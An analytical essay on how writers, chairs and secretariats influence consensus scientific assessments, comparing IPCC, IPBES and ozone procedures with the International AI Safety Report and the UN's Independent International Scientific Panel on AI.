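# How drafters and secretariats shape consensus scientific assessments of AI risk

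## Who writes, who advises and who signs a scientific assessment

A scientific assessment is a report that reviews existing research for policymakers and states what a group of experts jointly conclude from it. Governments have commissioned assessments of the ozone layer and the climate for more than three decades. There are now two such efforts for artificial intelligence, the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

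Each assessment has a panel of named experts who lend it their names or their advice. A panel is usually too large, and its members too busy, to write a long text together, so a smaller group picks the studies, writes the sentences and decides what to do with the comments. When a report lists forty or a hundred experts, a reader can't tell from the finished text whether it reflects the considered view of all of them or the view of the five people who wrote the draft, which everyone else found tolerable or had no time to contest.

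### The people involved

A drafter is anyone who writes or rewrites assessment text, whether a panel member, a hired writer or a member of staff. The term is useful because job titles are a poor guide to who does the writing. A lead author, for instance, is an expert formally responsible for the text of a chapter, and a coordinating lead author heads the chapter team. Yet under the procedures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2013), lead authors "may not necessarily write original text themselves". They synthesise passages, graphs and data sent by contributing authors, and may edit, merge or amend this material.

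A chair or several co-chairs run the assessment. In the IPCC they belong to an elected board of scientists, the bureau, whose members also select the authors. Expert reviewers comment on the drafts. Review editors, who are not on the chapter team, check that the authors properly considered those comments, though the lead authors remain responsible for the final text. In some assessments governments then approve the summary. The International AI Safety Report instead has an appointed writing group that drafts the text and a separate Expert Advisory Panel.

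The staff of a secretariat organise an assessment, convene its experts and handle its documents. A technical support unit is a small team, usually paid by a host government or institute, that serves the leaders of one part of a climate or biodiversity assessment. In the IPCC, the secretariat has less to do with the text than the support units do. Hannah Hughes interviewed and observed IPCC participants for *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, and found that the secretariat in Geneva mostly looks after meetings, money and outside relations. During a staffing review that began in 2008, the head of the secretariat asked for two science officers, but a task group turned the request down, saying that the support units already supplied the scientific expertise.

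The IPCC's support units have between five and fifteen staff each, who are the only people in the organisation working full time on producing the assessment. They administer the selection of authors, manage the review, and edit and harmonise the chapters. One staff member whom Hughes interviewed in 2010 was scheduling the work, supporting the chair and checking the science, and was also an author of the technical summary. These roles are hard to find in the formal rules. The IPCC's annex on tasks and responsibilities covers authors, reviewers, review editors and government contact points, but not the support units. Staff can also be drafters openly. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the core team that writes its synthesis report typically includes experts from the support units and the secretariat.

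### From outline to release

Assessments differ in their rules but follow much the same sequence. Someone sets an outline and someone chooses the authors. The authors review the evidence, write a draft, and revise it after reviewers comment. A few people then condense the result into a summary, and the organisers release it.

The 2026 ozone assessment is a useful example because NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, has published its timeline. Scientists were sent a discussion paper in 2024, and the lead authors and review editors were in place the same year. Chapter teams formed in January and February 2025, and their rough "zero order" drafts were due by 7 April. The lead authors discussed these with the assessment's steering committee in York later that month. Preliminary first drafts were due at the end of July, and outside experts reviewed the finished first drafts from mid-September.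 Second drafts were due in January 2026 and went to outside reviewers in late April. A meeting in Geneva on 20–24 July was to settle the executive summary.

Before each outside review of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, the steering committee read the drafts and the authors revised them, so the committee had a chance to influence every chapter before outside reviewers saw it. The executive summary is already public, but the full report isn't due until the end of 2026, so most people can read only the summary until then.

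### Climate, biodiversity and ozone

Two UN bodies set up the IPCC in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and the possible responses. The official "Panel" consists of 195 member governments, so it is clearer to call them the governments and to keep "panel" for experts. The governments agree the outline, nominate authors and elect the bureau, and the authors write the chapters. The governments then "accept" the chapters, which under the IPCC definition means they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. The summary for policymakers, the short version that governments and journalists mostly read, needs line-by-line approval, which means that the governments agree each sentence at a meeting with the authors present.

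The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) borrowed much of this design. Its governments meet as a Plenary, which accepts chapters and approves summaries line by line, by consensus. The main difference is that a standing Multidisciplinary Expert Panel picks the authors from lists of nominees. At most a fifth of those it selects may be nominated by scientific organisations and other stakeholders rather than governments. Each assessment's co-chairs draft the summary with some of the lead authors. During the session, the Plenary may also set up smaller contact groups, co-chaired by members of the IPBES bureau, to revise the summary.

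Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, requires member states to review their controls at least every four years with help from expert panels. Three panels assess the science of the ozone layer, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) describes how the science panel works. Governments set the terms of reference and suggested experts. A steering committee of nine, including the four co-chairs, suggested authors and reviewers, helped design the outline and wrote the first draft of the executive summary. Then 74 people met in Geneva for five days and approved the summary line by line. The list of participants includes the steering committee, authors, review editors, reviewers and invited experts, but no government delegations.

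| Text | Who drafts it | Who may change it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC chapters | Lead authors | Lead authors, after two rounds of comments | Governments accept the whole, without line-by-line debate |
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Working group co-chairs answer for the drafts | Governments in session, in consultation with authors | Governments, line by line |
| IPBES chapters | Report co-chairs and lead authors | The same people, guided by review editors and the expert panel | Governments accept the whole |
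| IPBES summary for policymakers | Report co-chairs with some lead authors | Governments in session, with co-chairs and coordinating lead authors present | Governments, line by line and by consensus |
| Ozone chapters | Lead authors and co-authors | The same people, after comments from the steering committee and reviewers | The authors finalise them, while review editors check the handling of comments |
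| Ozone executive summary | Steering committee | Scientists at the final meeting | The same scientists, line by line |

A table like this makes the rules look a little clearer than they are. The IPCC's procedures make the co-chairs responsible for drafts of the summary, but the IPCC says on its public page that the authors prepare the first draft. Both can be true, because someone can be responsible for a text without writing it. The rules alone therefore don't show who chose a particular sentence.

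### Influence and bias

Drafter influence is the difference between the published conclusion and the one the same panel would have reached with other drafters. Suppose a drafter writes that AI systems "could" help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and the sentence is published because none of the panel's forty experts objects. If another drafter had written that such systems "already do" help novices, the same experts might have accepted that too. The drafter's influence is then the difference between the two sentences. If the panel would have revised both drafts into the same final sentence, the drafter had no influence, however slanted either draft was.

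Drafter bias is a narrower category: influence that moves a conclusion away from what the evidence, or the panel's considered judgement, supports. A drafter who finds an important study that the experts missed, and changes the conclusion because of it, has influenced the report and improved it. Heavy editing may involve no influence if it only makes the same conclusion easier to read. A panel whose members all share a blind spot will probably publish a skewed conclusion whoever drafts the report, and the people who chose the panel are responsible for that fault.

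A draft can be judged by how well it reflects the evidence or by how well it reflects the panel's views, and these two standards can conflict. Suppose most of the panel thinks a risk is small, but the newest studies suggest otherwise. A drafter who follows the studies is faithful to the evidence but overrides the experts whose names are on the report. Whether to call that bias depends on what an assessment is for, and people who accuse drafters of bias should state which standard they are using.

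Drafters' influence on an assessment is hard to measure, mainly because nobody convenes the same panel twice with different writers. Experts form their opinions partly by reading the draft, so there is no baseline unless someone records their opinions beforehand. Chairs also tend to choose drafters whose judgement they trust, so a close match between a draft and the chair's views could mean that one persuaded the other or that they already agreed. The effect of omissions is even harder to measure, because reviewers comment on the text in front of them and can notice that a drafter left out a study only if they already know of it.

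### What researchers can learn, and how

Comparing successive drafts is the most direct method. Once governments have accepted a report, the IPCC and IPBES publish its formal review drafts, the comments on them and the authors' replies. A researcher can follow a sentence through the versions and see which comment preceded a change. But this record starts late, because by the first formal draft somebody has already fixed the outline, chosen the authors and sifted much of the literature. An unchanged sentence is also hard to interpret, since reviewers may have agreed with it or may not have read it closely.

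Interviews and observation reveal what the documents leave out. Hughes, for example, could describe the work of the support units only by talking to the people who did it. She also timed the speakers at an IPCC plenary in October 2010. Ten countries took about 69% of the speaking time from the floor. The seven countries that spoke most often all had a national on the bureau, and the top two, the United States and Switzerland, were also hosting support units. This is decent evidence that closeness to the process helps a government take part in it, but much weaker evidence that it changes the conclusions. An interviewee who spent three years editing chapters can describe their access, but can only guess how the chapters would have read without them, and may well overrate or underrate their own part.

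Data on who works with whom come from author lists, employers, past co-authorship and staff locations. They are good for showing when a few countries or institutions hold many of the positions. Britain and the United States each held a working group chair in five of the IPCC's first six assessment rounds, and the support unit generally sits in the chair's institution. Hughes also cites authorship research that found experts from developing countries have less influence over the content of IPCC reports. However, a shared employer or a joint paper shows only that one person had an opportunity to influence another, and two people may write together because they already agreed.

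Experiments can provide the comparison that a single assessment lacks. A researcher gives comparable groups the same studies but different first drafts, then compares the conclusions they are willing to sign. Random assignment addresses the concern that drafters and panels already had similar views. But volunteers who spend an afternoon on a two-page text have less to lose than scientists who must defend a report under their own names, and less expertise to catch a bad sentence. The effect could be larger or smaller in a real panel, so an experimental result is most persuasive when drafts or interviews from actual assessments support it.

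### Why panels delegate

The scale of the work makes delegation necessary. For the IPCC's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), a web guide updated in 2018, counts more than 830 lead authors and review editors, about 2,000 expert reviewers and over 140,000 review comments. An author who spent one minute on each comment would need more than 2,300 hours, which is longer than a normal working year. IPCC authors have other jobs, and the IPCC does not pay them. Someone has to divide the comments among the authors, and whoever does so decides which comments each author sees.

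Large groups are much better at correcting a text than at starting one. The IPCC allows governments five to seven working days to get through a synthesis report, which has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. Even then, they start with a complete draft that has already been reviewed and revised. The 74 scientists in Geneva could approve the ozone summary within a week because nine people had given them a draft to work from.

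Assessments also rely on drafters for their writing skill. An expert on stratospheric chemistry may not be good at explaining it to a minister, and a chapter written by a dozen specialists tends to be hard to follow. A full-time editor can notice that two chapters use the same word for different things, or that a caveat on one page is missing from the next. Such edits change sentences and sometimes conclusions, and the experts may be grateful for them. A drafter's influence on a conclusion is therefore not proof that anything went wrong, but suspicion is reasonable when the experts could not see the drafter's changes or saw them too late to reverse them.

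## How the International AI Safety Report is written

The chair of the International AI Safety Report makes the final decision on every sentence. The report's procedures don't provide for a line-by-line approval meeting like the ones for the climate and ozone summaries.

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it, and he has chaired every edition since. The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and makes no policy recommendations.

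### Powers under the 2024 procedures

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 short paragraphs of principles and procedures. The chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including the wording. The chair also appoints senior advisers to direct and support the writers, and doesn't need anyone else's consent for any of these decisions.

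Governments choose the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participant in the Bletchley summit nominates a member, and so does the United Nations. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, with the chair presiding, and its members comment on drafts. If they can't reach consensus, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection noted in the report, but the panel doesn't vote, and the chair doesn't have to change the text however many members object.

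The secretariat has more duties but no formal power over the text. Its staff recruit the writers and advise the chair on whom to pick. They form the panel with the governments concerned, convene it, collate its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also advise the chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience, which could give them a reason to comment on almost any sentence.

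Suppose one panel member complains that a passage exaggerates the threat to jobs, and another complains that it plays the threat down. The staff could present these as two objections that each need an answer, or as a sign that the passage is about right. The chair still makes the decision, but may be relying on the staff's version of the disagreement. The procedures don't require anyone to show the chair or the writers the original comments, and there is no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors to check how the comments were handled. This doesn't mean that the staff have misused their position, but the rules would do little to expose it if they had.

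Strictly speaking, these rules have also expired. The government limited the paragraphs on organisation and disputes to the first two publications, the interim report and the first full report, and said that the document should be reviewed and updated before any more appeared. There is no sign that this happened. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the web notice that accompanies the procedures, logs only one change after February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) briefly describe the process behind the second full report without mentioning revised procedures. They write that the chair has ultimate responsibility, so the old arrangement seems to have continued by habit.

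### Five publications

There have been three main editions and two shorter "key updates". The counts below come from the contributor lists in each.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, Jan 2025 | First update, Oct 2025 | Second update, Nov 2025 | Second full report, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Lead writers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chapter leads | – | – | – | – | 3 |
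| Core writers | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 | 16 | 11 | 24 |
| Advisers to the chair | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Panel nominees | 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| Secretariat, UK staff | Not named | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Secretariat, Mila staff | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mila is the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The panel figures for the two updates and the 2026 report are totals of the countries and organisations represented, because the members' names are listed on a website rather than in those editions.

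The writing team had about six months to produce the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer and Sören Mindermann of Mila was scientific lead. Both kept their roles for the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). All 15 of the other writers also stayed, and 13 more joined. Among the writers of the full report, Tobin South led both privacy sections and Shayne Longpre led the copyright section, according to the MIT Media Lab's notice about the two researchers, also titled *International AI Safety Report*.

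The leadership of the writing team then changed almost completely, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers. Privitera and Mindermann planned the second report as advisers to the chair from February to July 2025, then stayed on as consultants. The contributor lists in the two updates name both as "Interim Lead 2026".

The 2026 report introduced the titles of chapter lead and core writer. Nine of its 33 writers are lead writers, chapter leads or core writers, and all nine had worked on both updates. Only one of the nine, Philip Fox, had written for the January 2025 report, compared with 13 of all 33 writers. Of the 24 senior advisers, 23 had served before.

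Most of the writers changed between the first and second reports, while the chair stayed the same and the advisers and nominating governments nearly so. This is about as close as the report has come to a test of drafter influence. But the evidence also changed a great deal over that year, and Bengio and the team narrowed the second report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Comparing the two texts therefore can't isolate the new writers' influence.

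Publicity for the report commonly claims that 100 experts produced it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) credits "over 100 AI experts" but lists 92 authors: the chair, his two advisers, 33 writers, 24 senior advisers and 32 nominees. The remaining experts are presumably reviewers. Only about a third of the 92 have a writing role.

### What the panel lends its name to

The organisers have become more careful to discourage readers from assuming that the panel, nominated by about 30 governments, endorses the report. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) added to its list of contributors a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. The same words appear in the November update and the 2026 report, but not in the contributor lists of the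 two earlier editions. In the interim report, Bengio had thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" as well as for comments on the full draft, which sounds like more than technical feedback.

One likely reason for the change is that many nominees are officials. The July 2025 membership list, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, includes France's national coordinator for AI, a director general in Türkiye's industry ministry and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. An official can comment more freely if nobody will take the comments for government approval. But the list also describes the panel's duties, and members are supposed to "share and promote the findings" at home even though they have no power to approve them.

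The panel's role is to give "technical feedback", but this can still influence the report. For example, a member who points out that a study doesn't support a sentence may well change the conclusion. However, members seem to get this opportunity fairly late. As Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 process, outside specialists review early drafts, and the panel reviews a consolidated draft at the same stage as the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers and the chair then incorporate feedback "where appropriate".

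The disclaimer also changed. The first three publications state that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular writer or adviser, or of the supporting governments. This is odd, because the chair had the final decision on the wording. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) softened the disclaimer to "does not necessarily represent" without giving a reason, and the 2026 report keeps that wording. The new version is more believable, but it still doesn't show which experts agree with which findings.

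### The chair's note of January 2025

The clearest public example of the chair acting alone is a two-page note at the front of the first full report. After the writers stopped work on 5 December 2024 but before the report was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science.

In the note, Bengio called one of the results a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and asked readers to keep the new capabilities in mind when reading the report's risk assessments. He also warned that nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects.

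So one person's reading of a company's own test results came before the key findings and qualified every risk assessment after them. The procedures permitted this, but the note contains no statement that the panel or the other writers had reviewed it. Still, the alternatives look worse. Without the note, the report would have been out of date when it came out, and a late rewrite of the chapters would have hidden the chair's judgement inside text that others had reviewed. The note is labelled as his, so a reader who disagrees with him can discount it. Later evidence also supported his reading. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported large gains in mathematics and coding from "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, as o3 did.

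They introduced the updates because, in Bengio's view, the field moves too fast for a single yearly report. A team of 13 or 18 writers covers late evidence in each update, rather than the chair alone in a note, but this is still far fewer people than the full list of contributors.

### Independent experts and government staff

The interim report states that, under the chair's leadership, "the independent experts writing this report collectively had full discretion over its content". The 2025 and 2026 reports repeat this with small changes. In the abstract of the 2026 report, however, Bengio mentions more than 100 contributors and then says "these independent experts" had full discretion. Read literally, that includes the government nominees, who gave only technical feedback. The procedures gave the discretion to Bengio as chair. Most likely, he shares it with the writers in practice, and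 the abstract is loosely worded.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, hosts the secretariat and provided nine of its 14 named members for the 2026 report. The other five came from Mila. The report is Crown property, has a serial number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and lists an address there for enquiries. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, presented the interim report as one of the institute's own products, with the words "we published".

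The British government could also influence the report in other ways. The secretariat thanked the institute, among other British organisations, for feedback on the interim report. The UK's 2025 nominee to the panel was the chief scientific adviser of the same department. Other governments had nominees too, but none of them ran the secretariat.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) responds to doubts about independence by stating, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." Officials describe the secretariat's work as operational support. Bengio has written that the government's agreement to "complete independence" for the scientists was important to him, and he was well placed to notice if the government broke that promise.

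That is good evidence that ministers didn't dictate the findings. It doesn't settle whether staff influenced them, because staff can change a text through helpful suggestions that nobody regards as interference. The denial is also too strong. On the same page, the government praises the "valuable input" of industry and civil society reviewers and explains that the chair and writers included feedback where needed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among those reviewers. If a comment from one of them changed a conclusion, industry had some influence, perhaps for the better. The government probably meant that no company or ministry could insist on a change, which is a more modest and plausible claim.

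No published evidence shows that British staff changed a conclusion. But the procedures don't require anyone to publish the drafts or the panel's comments, so an outsider would struggle to find such evidence if it existed.

### Criticism of the host and the writers

The fullest criticism of these arrangements is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., August 2024), which drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute. The paper objected that the UK had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the chair full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The paper also criticized the scope as narrow, noting that the report covered risks when many countries care as much or more about benefits.

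The critics also praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of advanced AI risks, and said it had a diverse group of writers. Among them, Kwan Yee Ng was already one of the project's writers, Scott Singer became one for the 2026 report, and Claire Dennis, who shared first authorship of the critique, was working in the secretariat by January 2025.

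The UK government gives a different account, saying that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true. The procedures make the secretariat responsible for forming the panel, so somebody probably drafted them before the panel existed, and its members could then have accepted terms set by that first draft.

Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible successors to the UK as host of the secretariat: the network of national AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the International Science Council. They saw drawbacks in each, and accepted that the UK might have to continue for a while. In a January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until countries agreed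 on a long-term international home. A year later, the secretariat was still in the British institute.

The praise for the writers' diversity needs some qualification, because every university on the 2026 list of writers is in Europe or North America. Among the other organisations, Ng's employer, Concordia AI in Beijing, is a rare exception. A writer's employer is a poor guide to their nationality or opinions, though, and the writers do come from many fields. The reviewers are more widely spread and include the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia and Digital Umuganda. The panel also has nominees from Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda. People from poorer countries therefore have much more chance to comment on the text than to write it.

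Similar worries apply to the chair. Bengio has strong public views on AI risk and now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him warning that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. A chair with such views could bias a report through his choice of writers, without editing their drafts. That possibility is a reason to examine the text closely, but it isn't evidence that the report is biased.

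The best argument for a powerful chair is speed. Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's cycle at five to seven years, and most of an AI report that took that long would be useless when it appeared. They also warned that government involvement in drafting can dilute findings. A chair who can settle disputes makes a six-month interim report possible, but the result then depends heavily on that chair's judgement.

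### Which governments were missing in 2026

The United States is the only country that had a nominee on the panel in January 2025 and none in the 2026 report. It still had a member on the July 2025 list, and both autumn updates refer to a panel with 30 countries. By February 2026 the panel had 29 countries, plus the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international agreements, as they were elsewhere at the time.

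Australia and the Philippines had also looked doubtful because their seats were awaiting nominations in July 2025, but the 2026 report lists both among the nominating countries. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The American absence is easy to miss in the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), which describes a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That count is accurate only because it includes three organisations, which bring the total to 32. The chair doesn't need any government's approval, so the US could withhold its name but could not stop publication. Under the consensus rule of the biodiversity assessments, a country with the same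 objections could have held up the summary until it was changed.

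## How the UN scientific panel on AI is staffed and drafts its reports

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs it. The resolution that created the panel has a single sentence about staff and doesn't give anyone the final word on the panel's reports. By contrast, Bengio can settle any dispute over the International AI Safety Report himself.

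### What resolution 79/325 requires

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, sets up a panel of 40 experts. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, rather than representing their governments or employers. Each year they must publish a summary report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", which the panel takes to mean that it makes no recommendations. They can also issue thematic briefs on single subjects whenever they see a need. The panel reviews existing research and does not cover military uses of AI.

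The members elect up to three vice-chairs and a pair of co-chairs, who must come from a richer and a poorer country respectively. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but governments don't approve the text as they do for the climate and biodiversity summaries.

Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep disclosing theirs. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it doesn't require staff to disclose conflicts. Candidates must also commit to taking a substantial part in "meeting, drafting and reviewing", so governments evidently expected the experts to do much of the writing.

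The resolution that created the panel asks the Secretary-General to "facilitate" appropriate secretariat support within existing resources and mandates. This support should draw on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a forum for UN bodies that work on AI. The resolution also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. These provisions leave open who employs the staff, what they do, and whether they may write any of the report.

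### How the staffing clause lost its details

Earlier drafts were more specific about the secretariat. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the first consultations, placed it inside the UN, working with UN agencies. The first full draft named three bodies: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) responded to that draft paragraph by paragraph but did not comment on this provision, which mattered more to governments than to the ICC.

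| Draft, 2025 | Who would choose the members | Who would support them |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | A secretariat within the UN |
| Zero draft, March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; General Assembly elects 40 advisers | UN bodies including ODET, the ITU and UNESCO |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from governments' nominees and half the Secretary-General's choice | The same three bodies |
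| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; General Assembly appoints | The UN system, with no body named |
| Third revision, 24 June | Secretary-General proposes a list of 40; General Assembly appoints | The UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in the third revision | As in the third revision |

The second revision of the draft resolution, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), dropped all three names. In *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, described the new wording as more flexible. Three weeks later, the third revision, under the same title, added the Inter-Agency Working Group.

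Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he writes that UN bodies with overlapping mandates compete for shrinking donor money, lobby governments to strengthen their own position, and offer advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics, he says, and to leave working methods and the content of reports to the experts. They were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to ODET and preferred to spread the work across the agencies.

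The drafts are consistent with what Oweke says about ODET, whose name disappeared from the text in June. They give less support to the second point, because the adopted text doesn't confine staff to logistics, and "appropriate" support could well include drafting. If governments agreed on such a limit, they left it out of the one document that instructs the Secretary-General. Oweke calls the resolution vague and says governments adopted it out of expediency after failing to agree on more.

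Governments also disagreed about their own role. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes one such channel in the May text, a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The plenary was no longer in the text by early June.

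The zero draft would also have put its 20 appointed experts in charge of the writing. They would have overseen every publication and chosen the chairs of the working groups, while the 40 elected advisers contributed. The International AI Safety Report has a fairly similar division between a writing group and an advisory panel. The final resolution set up one panel of 40 equal members, who had to divide the work themselves.

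Oweke points out that the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply its rules of procedure, with no guidance from the resolution. For the IPCC and IPBES, governments write these rules, including those on preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest.

### Three UN bodies with two jobs

In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly his list of 40 names for the panel. He announced in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the ITU and UNESCO would provide members of the secretariat. His special envoy, Amandeep Gill, who is also the UN's under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies, would coordinate it.

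Governments removed from the draft the three bodies that the zero draft had suggested for the work in March 2025. The resolution named no specific bodies, which left the choice to the Secretary-General, and he chose the same three, with ODET in the lead.

The same three bodies, the ITU, ODET and UNESCO, had already screened the candidates. Guterres credited them with an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. An open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* about the panel, and about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

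An office can shape the conclusions more by screening 2,600 people than by editing the prose, as with Bengio's choice of writers for the International AI Safety Report. There is no evidence that the three bodies favoured any view of AI risk, and the resolution's criteria on expertise, discipline, geography and gender limited their choice. But the elements paper and the May draft included a separate selection committee, which would have kept choosing the experts apart from serving them. Governments dropped the committee in the same revision that removed the three names.

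The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. The ICC had argued for including such people, saying that much of the expertise on AI is in companies. Both points seem partly right. A panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build these systems, and four members out of 40 can't dictate a consensus, though they could delay one.

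### Three months to a Preliminary Report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It had to have something ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The writing took only "about a month and a half", Ressa said at the launch, according to the UN transcript.

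On its web page, the UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in July. The panel called its report preliminary instead, which was sensible given the time available. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

Bengio told governments on 19 June that the panel drafted in seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety (transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule and circulated drafts, but had no extra say over the content. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met online each week.

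An editorial group also came out of the in-person meeting in Madrid in April. It had at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly and handled "time-sensitive editorial decisions", which in the last weeks before a deadline could mean almost any decision. Its meetings were open too, but most members already had two or three meetings a week, on top of their ordinary jobs and across many time zones. The volunteers probably had more influence on the final wording than other members.

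Still, this is an unusually open way to write an assessment. An IPCC author has no particular reason to sit in on another chapter's meetings, and the advisers to the International AI Safety Report seem to see a full draft fairly late. A member of the UN panel who disliked a paragraph could have objected while it was still being written. The published report claims "broad consensus" rather than every member's endorsement of every point, so it is hard to tell how often anyone objected.

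The panel's account of its process mentions no outside reviewers, so apparently nobody else was responsible for catching mistakes that all 40 members missed. The IPCC, by contrast, puts its chapters through two rounds of outside comments. The panel describes its report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts later, and Bengio told governments that the panel might set up a mechanism for this.

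The bibliography suggests that the drafters were rushed. Among its 386 entries, a study of flattering chatbots appears under two consecutive numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also listed twice. Most likely someone merged the working groups' lists and ran out of time to clean them up. The duplicates don't affect the findings, but they would have been easy to fix.

The Preliminary Report also cites Bengio's other report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. It is normal for a co-chair's ideas to appear in a report, but a government that finds the same argument in both assessments shouldn't count it as two independent opinions.

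### The people on the staff page

The last page of the Preliminary Report lists 21 people under the heading "Panel Secretariat".

| Role | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Amandeep Gill, the UN under-secretary-general |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
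| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), UN Department of Peace Operations (1) |

ODET therefore runs the schedule, the fundraising and the publicity, although Oweke says governments didn't want to give it the secretariat. The other agencies do some of the work, mostly as rapporteurs.

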